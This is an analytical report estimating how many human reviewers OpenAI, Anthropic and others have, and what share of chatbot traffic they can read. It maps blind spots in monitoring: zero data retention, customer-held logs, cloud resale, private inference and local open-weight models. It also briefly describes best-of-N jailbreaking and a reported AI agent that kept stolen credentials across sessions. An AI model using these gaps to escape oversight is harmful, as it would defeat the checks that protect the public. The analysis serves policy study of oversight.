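The contractors mark down patronising language, for example, and any claim by the chatbot to have had its own experiences. The work pays more than $50 an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. One contractor called it "very rote" and complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. Staffing firms such as Mercor and Crossing Hurdles hire the contractors, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno's *ChatGPT не е толкова личен*.

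Project Lily's contractors point out obvious mistakes but do not otherwise check facts. Tom's Hardware inferred that at least one other team does, so even more people may be reading chats for quality. It also reported that the project is separate from the manual checks for users who might want to hurt someone, which matters more for this count.

If OpenAI had 50 safety reviewers, counting 300 raters among them would make the team look seven times as large as it was.

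Raters also see different chats than safety reviewers do, since safety reviewers look at flagged ones. OpenAI can use consumers' conversations to improve its models unless they turn that setting off, and the setting is off by default for business and educational customers. Unless OpenAI deliberately sends flagged chats to Project Lily, a rater would come across a dangerous chat mostly by chance.

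Still, the project shows that OpenAI can find hundreds of people to read chats when it wants them, at a modest cost by its standards. A thousand contractors working 2,000 hours a year at $50 an hour would earn $100 million in total, less than a tenth of one percent of the $122 billion OpenAI raised in its 2026 funding round. Safety reviewers would cost more, because they would need more training than raters and wider access to accounts, and some of the material is disturbing. But cost alone does not rule out a large outsourced review team at OpenAI, which is the main reason for including a high assumption below.

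### Anthropic

Two groups within Anthropic's Safeguards team read user content: threat investigators and an enforcement team. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, an overview of the investigators' work, lists the enforcement team as one of the sources that alert them to suspicious activity, along with detection software, outside partners and public information. The investigators review what the person did, try to work out who is behind it, and ban the accounts involved. They also use their findings to improve the classifiers. The enforcement team is closer to the "safety reviewers" in the formula.

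A July 2026 job advertisement gives some idea of how that team works. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Account Takeover & Credential Abuse* (2026), which survives as a copy on the site Fast AI Jobs, describes a role dealing with stolen accounts. When a criminal misuses Claude with a customer's stolen password, the customer can appear to be responsible, and a ban then punishes the victim. The new analyst would be responsible for the whole process, from detecting a theft to deciding when the customer gets the account back. Anthropic described its handling of these cases at the time as "ad hoc incident response".

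This suggests a small team, at least in that area. A large, long-established review operation would probably already have had a routine for stolen accounts, and would not have given the whole subject to one new hire. But this is weak evidence about the size of the rest of the team. Anthropic may have had few people working on account theft and many on, say, biological weapons.

The advertisement also shows that an analyst may spend little of the day reading chats. The analyst traces behaviour across accounts with database queries, writes policy, and works with engineers on telling victims from abusers. Anthropic would prefer someone who has written prompts for AI systems that review content, so part of the job may be instructing a model to do the reading. The salary is $245,000 to $285,000 a year, considerably more than OpenAI pays its response analysts. The vendors Anthropic gives as examples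 supply information about devices and networks, not people to read chats.

Anthropic also has its own quality review. According to Constantin, it applies to users who turn on the setting that lets the company improve its models with their chats. There is no figure for how many people do this review to compare with the "hundreds" at Project Lily.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google's privacy notice doesn't give the number of people who read Gemini chats, and even a published total would be hard to use for Google, Meta or Microsoft. All three run other large services, such as search, video and social networks, and the same moderators may work on several of them. Comparing a company's entire moderation team with one chatbot's traffic would make the chatbot look far better covered than it is. Counting only the specialists on the company's AI team would understate coverage if general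 moderators also handle reports about the chatbot.

The figure of two or three safety staff at xAI, from Mentat's summary of Olson's column, illustrates the second problem. Olson's readers cannot check how the staff were counted. Grok also runs inside the social network X, so X's moderators may handle some of its output. It would be unfair to treat the figure as the size of xAI's review team.

With so little to go on for these four companies, any low, middle and high assumptions for them would be invented.

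### A precise number with no source

The site that listed two widely repeated figures for OpenAI, 650 safety staff and 500,000 audits a day, marked them as unverifiable. Together they would answer the question almost completely, which probably helps them spread.

The claim cannot be checked, so it should not be used in any calculation. It is undated, and it is unclear whether the 650 includes researchers, contractors or both. An "audit" could mean a person reading a conversation or a classifier scoring one in a fraction of a second. The 650 is also more than three times the figure from the Musk trial. That does not prove it false, since the two figures could cover different groups, but a reader cannot tell whether they do.

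Ordinary company statistics can be just as unreliable. Unify's *How Many People Work at OpenAI?* (2026), a profile on a business-data site, put OpenAI's total staff at 2,659 in April 2026, about 1,800 fewer than the Financial Times had reported a month earlier. The same profile lists 5,012 people in New York, nearly twice its total for the company. It also lists 650 people in engineering. The match with the supposed 650 safety staff may be a coincidence, and nothing connects the two, but someone copying a number from a page like this could easily mislabel it.

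### Low, middle and high assumptions

The assumptions below cover safety reviewers only, whether the company employs them directly or through a vendor. None of the figures comes from the companies, and the middle one is a convenient reference point that isn't necessarily the most likely.

The range for OpenAI is wide because the total depends heavily on its vendors. A figure between the low and middle assumptions seems most plausible without outside reviewers, but including them could make it much higher. Anthropic's total is more uncertain in one respect, because no figure has been reported for its safety staff alone.

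The last numerical column shows how many of these people are at work on an average day, assuming everyone works five days a week and takes no holidays.

| Company | Assumption | Safety reviewers | At work on an average day | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Low | 50 | about 36 | About 17 people for round-the-clock cover in four specialities, inferred from a job advertisement, plus 33 for the "small team" on threats and for routine flags |
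| OpenAI | Middle | 200 | about 143 | The same size as the reported safety staff, used only as a guide to scale; allows for operations teams and some vendor staff |
| OpenAI | High | 1,000 | about 714 | Vendors supply most of the reviewers, in numbers like those of Project Lily or larger; affordable, but nobody has reported it |
| Anthropic | Low | 20 | about 14 | One analyst for each of about 20 kinds of abuse, extrapolated from the advertisement on stolen accounts |
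| Anthropic | Middle | 80 | about 57 | About half of the 170 safety staff that Olson's count leaves for two companies, again only as a guide to scale |
| Anthropic | High | 300 | about 214 | Outside reviewers in the hundreds, by analogy with OpenAI's raters; no direct evidence |

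## How does this compare with social media moderation?

Social media companies publish how many people moderate their users' posts, but AI developers don't publish an equivalent figure. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on how online services handle illegal and harmful content, requires very large platforms to report their moderator numbers. These are platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Multiplying their ratio of moderators to users by ChatGPT's user count gives a rough idea of how many reviewers ChatGPT would have if OpenAI staffed it like a social network.

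### Moderators per million users

TikTok and Meta report how many moderators cover the EU, while the totals for YouTube and X are worldwide, so the two kinds of count should not be mixed.

TikTok had 3,738 moderators for 189 million EU users in the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today. Meta had about 5,900, according to a separate Social Media Today report. EMARKETER's *Instagram pulls further ahead of Facebook in EU battle for user attention* gives 296.8 million EU users for Instagram and 263.5 million for Facebook. YouTube had the equivalent of more than 8,600 full-time moderators worldwide in June 2025, according to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025). X reported a worldwide total of 1,275. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) includes EU user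 numbers for YouTube and X for the second half of 2025.

| Platform | Moderators | Whom the count covers | EU users per month | Moderators per million EU users (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 3,738 | EU | 189 million | 19.8 |
| Facebook and Instagram | about 5,900 | EU | 296.8 to 560.3 million | 10.5 to 19.9 |
| YouTube | more than 8,600 | World | 479.4 million | about 18, if all of them worked only on EU content |
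| X | 1,275 | World | 64.8 million | about 20, on the same assumption |

Meta's ratio is a range because the same moderators serve Facebook and Instagram, and many people use both. If every Facebook user were also on Instagram, Meta would have 296.8 million different users. If nobody used both, it would have 560.3 million.

For YouTube and X, the last column is an upper limit, and the real EU ratio must be well below it. YouTube also lists moderators by language, and those for EU languages other than English add up to about 2,450, or 5 per million EU users. That count excludes English-speaking moderators and nearly 7,000 who review material that can be judged without knowing the language, such as nudity, so YouTube's true ratio is probably between 5 and 18 per million.

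In January 2026, the company claimed about 600 million monthly users worldwide for X and the Grok apps together, which works out to 2.1 X moderators per million users, a tenth of TikTok's EU ratio. The moderator count is older and comes from a report covering April to September of an unstated year. That year is most likely 2024, since X has other reports for August to October 2023 and for the second half of 2025.

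None of these headcounts is an exact count of full-time post reviewers. Google counts a YouTube moderator under a language if they reviewed at least ten videos in that language over six months, and its English total includes engineers and product managers. X's table of moderators' time in the job adds up to 1,329 people, 54 more than the total X reports.

The user numbers are also flawed. Trujillo and colleagues noticed that YouTube reported 47 million users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. If YouTube also overcounts its users in other countries, its real ratio is higher than the table shows.

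TikTok and Meta also report fewer moderators than they used to, so a comparison made two years ago would have set a higher standard for ChatGPT. *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024) reports that TikTok had 6,287 EU moderators in late 2023 and 6,354 in the first half of 2024. The current figure is about 41% lower. Some of that drop could come from a change in counting, because the EU introduced standard reporting forms in between. Meta's drop is harder to explain that way. It reported about 7,700 moderators in March 2026 and 5,900 in its next report, and it had already announced plans to replace moderators with AI.

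### ChatGPT with a platform's staff

ChatGPT's search feature had about 185.6 million average monthly users in the EU in the six months to 30 September 2026, according to OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. TikTok's EU audience is almost exactly the same size, so the simplest comparison is with the 3,738 moderators TikTok has for that audience.

The table below applies the range of ratios to that number and to ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide. It is an illustration, not an estimate of how many people OpenAI has or needs.

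| Ratio applied | ChatGPT in the EU | ChatGPT worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 per million (X, worldwide) | not applicable | about 2,550 |
| 10.5 per million (Meta, low end) | about 1,950 | about 12,600 |
| 19.9 per million (Meta, high end; TikTok is nearly the same) | about 3,700 | about 23,900 |

The largest figure is about three times the total workforce that OpenAI reportedly planned for the end of 2026. The middle assumption of 200 safety reviewers gives 0.17 reviewers per million weekly users. The high assumption of 1,000 gives 0.8, which is less than half of X's ratio.

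The figures in the EU column are probably too low, because OpenAI's number leaves out people who use ChatGPT but never its search feature. OpenAI also warns that it calculated this number only to comply with the DSA and that nobody should use it for anything else. The worldwide figures are somewhat low as well, because they apply ratios per monthly user to a count of weekly users.

A bigger problem, with the opposite effect, is that European ratios are a poor guide to the rest of the world if platforms staff other regions more thinly. There is some evidence that they do. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* combined DSA headcounts with estimates of how much people post in each language, and found far fewer moderators per unit of content for Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic than for English. I am therefore wary of the two larger worldwide figures.

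### How much do platform moderators get through?

A platform can have more moderators than OpenAI and still have too few. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) used the staffing that Twitter reported for August to October 2023 and assumed that 31% of the work went to hate speech. It also assumed that three people reviewed each tweet, each at a rate of 100 tweets an hour, which works out to about 33 tweets per hour of one person's time. On those assumptions, the staff could review about 1% of hateful tweets in Spanish and 25% in German. For English, the share rose appreciably only with thousands of moderators.

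Those are shares of the *hateful* tweets, and the share of all tweets would be far smaller. So a company could have many more moderators per user than OpenAI appears to have and still be unable to look at most of the content it wanted to catch.

Similarly, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. The remaining 6.1 million come to about 13 a day for each moderator at work, assuming a five-day week. Moderators also handle appeals and look at posts they decide to leave up, so this figure doesn't measure how fast they review posts. It does mean that software would have to do most of the removing even if moderators did nothing else.

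Comparing user counts may also hide differences in volume. Under the DSA, a person who only scrolls past other people's posts counts as a platform user, whereas nearly all ChatGPT users write something. Facebook and Instagram users produced "hundreds of billions" of pieces of content in the third quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). At 2.6 billion messages a day, ChatGPT's consumer plans would have taken in about 240 billion messages that quarter. Meta's figure is too vague to calculate a ratio, but ChatGPT's traffic was already within that range, from far fewer people.

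### Is a chat like a post?

AI chats differ most from social media posts in how many people see them. Removing a public video protects everyone who would have watched it, and a platform can have its moderators review the fastest-spreading videos first. Google measures its success by the share of YouTube views that go to videos that break its rules. It estimated this share at 0.14 to 0.15% in the second quarter of 2025 by having reviewers judge the videos in a sample of views. A chat usually has only one reader, so each decision by a reviewer at OpenAI provides less protection than one at YouTube.

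The person put at risk by a chat may never see it, as in the Tumbler Ridge case. In such cases, the value of a correct review decision does not depend on how many people read the chat.

Other users also report public posts, whereas somebody planning a crime with a chatbot is unlikely to report the conversation. This difference is smaller than it looks. According to a Social Media Today article on TikTok's work against hate speech, the platform said that it took down 96.3% of the content it removed for breaking its rules before any user reported it. If that is typical, platforms themselves already find most of what they remove. The companies' reports can exaggerate this, though. Google classes an action as its "own initiative" even when a user flagged the content under YouTube's rules, so a high share of own-initiative actions doesn't show that user reports were unimportant.

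User reports on social media provide a second way to find content that the software missed. Private chats with an AI mostly lack this, unless the user complains about the answer or shows the chat to someone else. I think this is the strongest reason for a chatbot company to have people review more than the flagged conversations, although it doesn't show how many people that would take.

The argument for fewer reviewers is that a chatbot company controls half of the conversation. Much of the harm lies in what the model writes, such as instructions for a weapon or encouragement to someone in a crisis. If a model keeps giving a dangerous answer, engineers can retrain it to change the answer for every user, whereas a social network has no such control over what its users post. The model can also refuse before it writes anything harmful, while moderators often review a post after people have seen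 it.

Platforms can also act early. YouTube, for example, uses hash-matching to remove known child abuse videos automatically. But hash-matching works only on material someone has already identified, while a model can refuse a request that nobody has made before.

So a much lower ratio than TikTok's could be reasonable for harm in the model's answers. Retraining helps less with harm that comes from the user. When someone describes a plan to attack a school, the model can refuse to help, but the user may still carry out the plan, and a reviewer may have to decide whether to close the account or call the police. The platforms' ratios don't show how many people this work needs, because platforms don't publish how many of their moderators do it.

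### What EU law makes AI developers disclose

The DSA also applies to parts of ChatGPT and Claude, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published reports under it for 2025. Since July 2025, companies have had to use standard forms that cover government orders, user notices, appeals, and how much of the moderation is automatic. According to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*, platforms must also give the number of moderators, counting their own staff separately from outside ones. Separate figures for OpenAI would resolve much of the uncertainty about its vendors.

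OpenAI's report for January to December 2025 consists of a cover letter and spreadsheets with the official figures. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* describes human moderation only in general terms, mentioning "human intervention" and "human oversight" alongside automated tools, and gives no headcount. The company reported under Articles 15 and 24 of the DSA, which also apply to smaller services, and not under Article 42, which contains the headcount rule. OpenAI leaves spreadsheet fields blank if it considers them not applicable.

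The letter covers EU activity on ChatGPT, ChatGPT search, the catalogue of user-made GPTs, the developer forum and the first version of Sora, a video generator, but it does not list the API. The number of "suspensions" reported for ChatGPT is not the number of people who lost access, because OpenAI counts warnings to users as suspensions of service and may count several actions against one piece of content.

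Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) is narrower still. It covers only "some aspects" of Claude.ai from May to December 2025, and Anthropic notes that the forms don't always suit such a service. The overview has no headcount. Besides classifiers and hash-matching, it mentions a search provider that blocks illegal web addresses at Anthropic's direction. The only staff it mentions reading Claude's answers are trainers, who read them to improve the model. As with OpenAI, the detailed figures are in separate files.

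If AI developers filled in the standard forms designed for social networks, their numbers could easily be as hard to compare as the networks' own. Trujillo and colleagues found faults in the standard reports of all eight platforms they checked. X listed more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total. YouTube reported that its automated moderation caught 0.15% of rule-breaking user content but nearly all rule-breaking ads, a gap so wide that it probably reflects different definitions.

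### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission moved ChatGPT into a stricter category by designating it a very large online search engine. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation, according to PPC Land (2026). Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts and can also search the web.

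Before the Commission's decision, lawyers argued about whether ChatGPT was a search engine under the DSA. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) concluded that a service that writes its own answers instead of listing links should fit that definition. The decision settles ChatGPT's status for now, but it is less clear how far the new duties apply to a long private conversation that never uses web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect supervision over the following months to answer many of the open questions.

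OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the EU's tougher online safety rules for ChatGPT. It must assess the serious risks that ChatGPT poses in the EU, take measures against them, set up an independent compliance function and pay for yearly outside audits. Breaches can cost up to 6% of global revenue, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*.

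Designation as a very large search engine probably does not bring a duty to publish moderator numbers. Article 42 of the DSA sets reporting rules for both very large platforms and very large search engines, but the paragraph on moderation staff, Article 42(2), names only platforms. Google, which runs both kinds of service, follows that reading. Its DSA report covers Google Search, but its table of moderators, which cites Article 42(2), gives numbers "for each VLOP" (very large online platform) and includes Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube but not Search.

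Google's practice does not bind the Commission, which could take a different view of a hybrid service. The Commission could also designate part of ChatGPT, such as the catalogue of GPTs, as a platform if that part had enough users. Regulators can demand data from OpenAI in any case, but they need not publish it. Unless the Commission does one of these things or regulators publish the data, OpenAI can meet its new duties without telling the public how many people review ChatGPT.

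Anthropic is further from any such duty. It calculated that it averaged "well below" 45 million EU users in the six months to 31 October 2025, which would leave Claude outside the strictest category.

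## Which traffic can the developer's staff not read at all?

The developer's staff can't read some traffic at all, and hiring more reviewers would not change that. The staffing estimates so far don't account for this. A business may have a contract under which the developer stores nothing. It may buy access to the model through a cloud company that keeps the records itself, or run a downloaded model on its own machines. Consumer chats are much more open to review, at least until the developer deletes them.

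### Zero data retention

By default, OpenAI keeps records of businesses' API use that its staff could read. It generates "abuse monitoring logs" for all API use and keeps them for up to 30 days. These logs may contain prompts and responses as well as classifier results. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it or if this is "reasonably necessary to protect our services or any third party from harm", according to terms quoted in an IntuitionLabs guide for life-science companies.

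Under *zero data retention* (ZDR), the developer does not store a customer's inputs and outputs after returning the answer. OpenAI offers ZDR on the API to "qualifying organizations", according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. Anthropic enables it separately for each organisation, on request to its sales team, according to its *API and data retention*.

Even under "zero" data retention, Anthropic's software screens each request as it arrives, and Anthropic keeps the classifier results. If the software flags a session, Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years. It may also keep data when the law requires it.

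A zero-data-retention (ZDR) customer's conversation can still reach a reviewer if a classifier flags it at the time. Staff can't read the rest, so they can't check a random sample to find out what the classifiers miss. If a request looks suspicious today, they can't look up what the same customer sent last week.

Anthropic's ZDR covers the API, and Claude Code when a business uses it with an API key. Business customers on the Claude Enterprise plan can get a separate version for Claude Code. ZDR does not cover consumer plans or the ordinary chat interface for teams and enterprises. Some API features store data even for ZDR customers. Anthropic keeps batches of requests for 29 days, for example, and uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them.

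Whether Anthropic retains the requests of its other API customers is less clear. The company calls 30-day retention "standard" in its account settings, but it also says it does not retain conversation content by default, except with its most capable models. The second statement may only describe how Anthropic designs individual features. If that statement applies to all API customers, staff can read much less API traffic than the number of ZDR agreements would suggest.

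### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Since 9 June 2026 Anthropic has no longer offered ZDR for its most capable models. It requires 30 days of retention for these "covered models", which include Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on every platform that sells them.

The reason, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for instance, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will get through. Software that checks each request and then discards it can't connect them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that Anthropic later described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent assigned tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials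 from one session to the next.

Retention makes human review possible but doesn't guarantee it. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the retained conversations. A few approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example when the software has flagged something. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless the software has flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

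Anthropic expected the rule to "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and worried about losing business if competitors did not follow. OpenAI did not, and it offers ZDR to eligible customers even on its most advanced models, according to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Less than three months after the rule took effect, Anthropic announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ordinary ZDR until EFS was ready. For those customers, Anthropic temporarily gave up the monitoring across requests that it had just called necessary.

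### What people can see under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

EFS went into public beta on 23 November 2026. It keeps the 30 days of data but moves them out of Anthropic's hands.

The usual real-time safeguards still apply to each customer request. The system then writes the input and output to the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys, and promptly deletes the temporary copies. The stored records can also include the model's reasoning, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026).

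Anthropic's monitoring software analyses a rolling window of this data for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs that someone has stolen a customer's credentials. Jon Turow, who runs safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the software does occasional 15-minute scans. If it finds something, it creates a "Safety Case", which lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the flagged transcripts, but contains none of their text.

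Anthropic also receives an alert, but neither its staff nor the cloud company's can open the conversation behind it. Accounts differ on how much the customer's own employees can read. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. But Exame, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the stored safety data is in a protected format that the customer's team cannot read directly.

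Both could be true if the team uses the transcript IDs to find the same conversations in the company's own records. But a customer that keeps no such records might have an alert about a conversation that nobody can read. That would be a serious gap, because Anthropic argues that a person who looks at a flag "still adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives". The product is in beta, so Anthropic may still change or clarify the documentation.

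It is also unclear whether the rule that lets Anthropic keep flagged content for two years applies under EFS. Anthropic states the rule for ZDR arrangements in general and calls the new arrangement "EFS ZDR". Turow's statement that Anthropic cannot access the data was about problems found in the stored records, so it doesn't settle what happens when a real-time classifier flags a request.

Not every EFS customer will prevent Anthropic's staff from reviewing its traffic. Anthropic lets customers choose separately whether to store data in their own cloud, hold their own keys and have review fully automated. A bank could keep the data in its own account and still allow Anthropic's staff to review it. The number of EFS customers, if Anthropic ever publishes it, would therefore not show how much traffic its staff cannot read.

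Leaving review to the customer makes sense for many of the threats EFS is meant to catch. A bank wants to know if someone has stolen its password, or if one of its agents has broken into an internal database. Its staff are also cleared to read privileged or confidential material, while Anthropic's reviewers may not be. The arrangement is much weaker when the customer itself is misusing the model. A company that uses Claude to run a fraud would be asked to investigate itself, and Anthropic would have to decide what to do based on an alert and the customer's account of what happened.

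### Models sold through cloud companies

Many businesses buy access to Claude from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Whether Anthropic's staff could ever see these businesses' requests depends on whether Anthropic or the cloud company processes the data, and the same cloud company may offer both arrangements.

| Where the customer buys Claude | Who processes the data |
|---|---|
| Claude API | Anthropic |
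| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic |
| Claude on Google Cloud, managed by Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon |
| Claude on Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google |

The two Amazon products differ in who runs the computers that produce the answers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, runs them for Bedrock. Anthropic runs them for Claude Platform on AWS, while AWS handles logins and billing.

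For Bedrock and the Google-managed version, Anthropic refers customers to the cloud company's own retention terms. The 30-day retention requirement for covered models still applies there, but Anthropic says the data stays with the cloud company. Under EFS, the cloud company also runs the safeguards, and all the data stays within its systems.

Anthropic's reviewers cannot read this traffic, but Amazon or Google may have staff who can read some of it under those companies' own terms. A comparison of Claude's total usage with the number of Anthropic's reviewers would leave those people out. The same problem arises for OpenAI, because many customers use its models through Microsoft's Foundry.

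### Deleted and temporary chats

Consumers have fewer ways to stop staff from reading their chats. Anthropic already stored the inputs and outputs of its Free, Pro and Max plans, so the 30-day rule changed nothing for them. Google can still review Gemini chats for safety even when "Keep Activity" is turned off.

Deleting a chat shortens the time in which someone could read it, but a reviewer may have opened it already. A temporary chat does not appear in the user's history, but if the company keeps a copy for a while, someone could still read it during that time. In Claude's business versions, the customer decides how long to keep chats, although a user may delete one sooner.

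Deletion hardly affects how much the staff can read, because a team that can read one message in a thousand would leave almost all of them unread even if the company kept everything forever. Deletion matters when the reason to look comes late. In the Tumbler Ridge case, eight months passed between the flag and the shooting. If a similar person used a service that deletes logs after 30 days, and the software missed the warning signs, the early chats would probably be gone by the time of the attack.

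### Private processing

Encryption normally protects data while it travels or sits in storage, but the developer has to decrypt a prompt before the model can answer it, and its systems then hold the text in readable form. OpenAI is testing private inference, which would hide prompts and responses from the company even during processing. Metz describes it as an alpha test, so it probably accounts for very little traffic so far.

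If private inference works as described, OpenAI's staff could not read a conversation even if they had an urgent reason to. Classifiers could still check it, but they would have to run inside the protected system and send out only a result. For example, OpenAI could learn that a classifier had found a likely attempt to build malware, but could not check whether the classifier was right.

OpenAI is also previewing Private Safety Processing, a system that resembles EFS. It looks for patterns across related requests and returns limited safety signals, according to Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models*. The content stays on the customer's systems or under encryption keys that the customer controls. This system covers only the records used for safety checks, while private inference also covers the moment when the model produces its answer. OpenAI has given few technical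 details about either system.

### Models on the user's own machines

The weights of an open-weight model, the numbers it learned in training, are public. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can download the model and run it there. Prompts to that copy never reach the developer, so its staff have no logs to read, flags to check or accounts to close. OpenAI and Google have both released open-weight models alongside their hosted ones.

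The developer also loses most of its other means of control. A user can retrain the downloaded copy so that it no longer refuses anything. If the developer later finds a dangerous weakness, it can fix the next version, but it can't change the copies that people already have.

Some people use open-weight models through a hosting company instead. That company could keep logs and have people review them, much as Amazon could for Claude on Bedrock.

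The developers' usage totals don't include use on private machines, so it doesn't lower the review share that the formula gives. It may still matter a good deal for safety, since someone whom OpenAI bans from ChatGPT can continue with a downloaded model that nobody monitors.

### How much traffic is closed?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set out rules for retention, but none of them is known to publish the share of its traffic that falls under ZDR or similar terms. The effect can only be shown with an invented figure. If 40% of a developer's tokens are closed to its staff, and they read 0.1% of the rest, they read 0.06% of the whole:

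(1 − 0.40) × 0.1% = 0.06%

This assumes that the staff read a fixed share of the open traffic. If the number of reviewers is fixed instead, a team with time to read 0.1% of all traffic can spend that time on the open 60%. It then reads about 0.17% of the open traffic, which is still 0.1% of the total. But it still can't read any of the closed traffic, and even a team large enough to read everything open to it would cover only 60% of all traffic.

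The closed share also depends heavily on whether repeated text is counted. Agent tasks use about 18 trillion tokens a week and ordinary chat about 9 trillion, by the earlier estimates. If 60% of the agent tokens came from customers with ZDR and all the chat was open, about 40% of all tokens would be closed. But most of an agent's tokens are repeated text. If each piece of text were counted once, as a person would read it, only about 5% of the material would be closed.

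## What share of the traffic could people read?

OpenAI's staff can open most consumer chats, at least for a while, so time is the main limit on how much they read. A thousand reviewers who did nothing but read could get through about 1 in 3,500 of the messages people send to ChatGPT. This estimate depends on how fast a person can read an exchange (one message and its reply). The evidence for that speed comes from moderators' work targets and research on reading speed.

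### How fast can a reviewer read?

Barrett (2020), in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, interviewed Christopher Gray, who moderated Facebook posts in Dublin for an outside contractor. Gray's managers expected him to spend 30 to 60 seconds on each item, which came to 600 to 800 items in an eight-hour shift with breaks. Facebook says its contractors don't enforce quotas.

Other moderators have had to work faster. A TikTok moderator in Bogotá interviewed by The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2022) had a target of 900 videos a day. He had seven hours after two hours of breaks, which left 28 seconds to watch and judge each video. University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) reports that moderators in India routinely got around 1,500 items per eight-hour shift, or one every 19 seconds. They coped by choosing items they could judge quickly and leaving the complex ones. On some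 platforms they were more likely to remove a post than to make it less visible, because removal took two steps instead of four.

Reading research suggests that these speeds are too fast for careful work on text. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) estimated from 190 studies that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute, with most between 175 and 300. A short exchange of 300 tokens is about 225 words, which takes an average reader 57 seconds.

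To finish in 30 seconds, the reviewer would have to read at 450 words per minute, the speed that the reading researcher Carver gave for skimming. Brysbaert, who reviews Carver's work, finds little evidence for Carver's scheme of separate reading speeds, so 450 is best taken as a rough figure for someone who isn't reading every word.

Thirty seconds per exchange is therefore quick and leaves no time for a decision, which is acceptable when calculating the most that people could read. If everything else takes two hours of an eight-hour shift, a reviewer has six hours for reading, enough for 720 exchanges a day. This is within the range Gray described.

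Real output may be much lower. In 2020, users and software reported more than 3 million items a day on Facebook, and 15,000 moderators covered Facebook and Instagram, according to Barrett. If they worked five days a week, about 10,700 were at work on an average day, or one for every 280 items. This measure is imprecise because some of them were working on Instagram, but it suggests that 720 is more likely to be too high than too low.

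Working at this pace also causes mistakes. Mark Zuckerberg conceded in 2018 that Facebook's moderators made the wrong call in more than one case in ten. At that error rate, 1,000 reviewers each reading 720 exchanges a day would misjudge at least 72,000 of them.

### ChatGPT's messages

The last daily total that OpenAI announced, in July 2025, was 2.5 billion messages. With 1,000 reviewers at work, the calculation is:

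- 3,600 seconds ÷ 30 = 120 exchanges per hour
- 120 × 6 hours = 720 exchanges per reviewer per day
- 720 × 1,000 reviewers = 720,000 exchanges per day
- 720,000 ÷ 2.5 billion = 0.029%, or about 1 in 3,500

Reading everything would take about 3.5 million reviewers working every day, or 4.9 million working five days a week.

Traffic has grown since then. At the 4.5 billion messages a day estimated for late 2026, the same 1,000 people could read 1 message in 6,250. The next table shows the share that OpenAI's review team could read at each of its three assumed sizes, counting only the people at work on an average day.

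| Safety reviewers (assumed) | At work each day | Exchanges they could read per day | Share of 2.5 billion | Share of 4.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36 | about 26,000 | 1 in 96,000 | 1 in 174,000 |
| 200 | 143 | about 103,000 | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 44,000 |
| 1,000 | 714 | about 514,000 | 1 in 4,900 | 1 in 8,800 |

OpenAI could not read even 1% of ChatGPT's messages by reassigning its own staff. If all of its roughly 4,500 employees, the number reported in March 2026, spent a day reading chats, they would get through 3.2 million exchanges. That is 0.13% of the traffic if the total is 2.5 billion, and 0.07% if it is 4.5 billion. The 8,000 employees OpenAI reportedly planned to have by the end of the year could read 0.13% of the larger total.

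A thousand reviewers could read a larger share of one country's messages if they read none from other countries. Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count* reports that about 330 million of the 2.5 billion daily messages came from users in the United States. If the reviewers read only those, they could cover 1 in 460.

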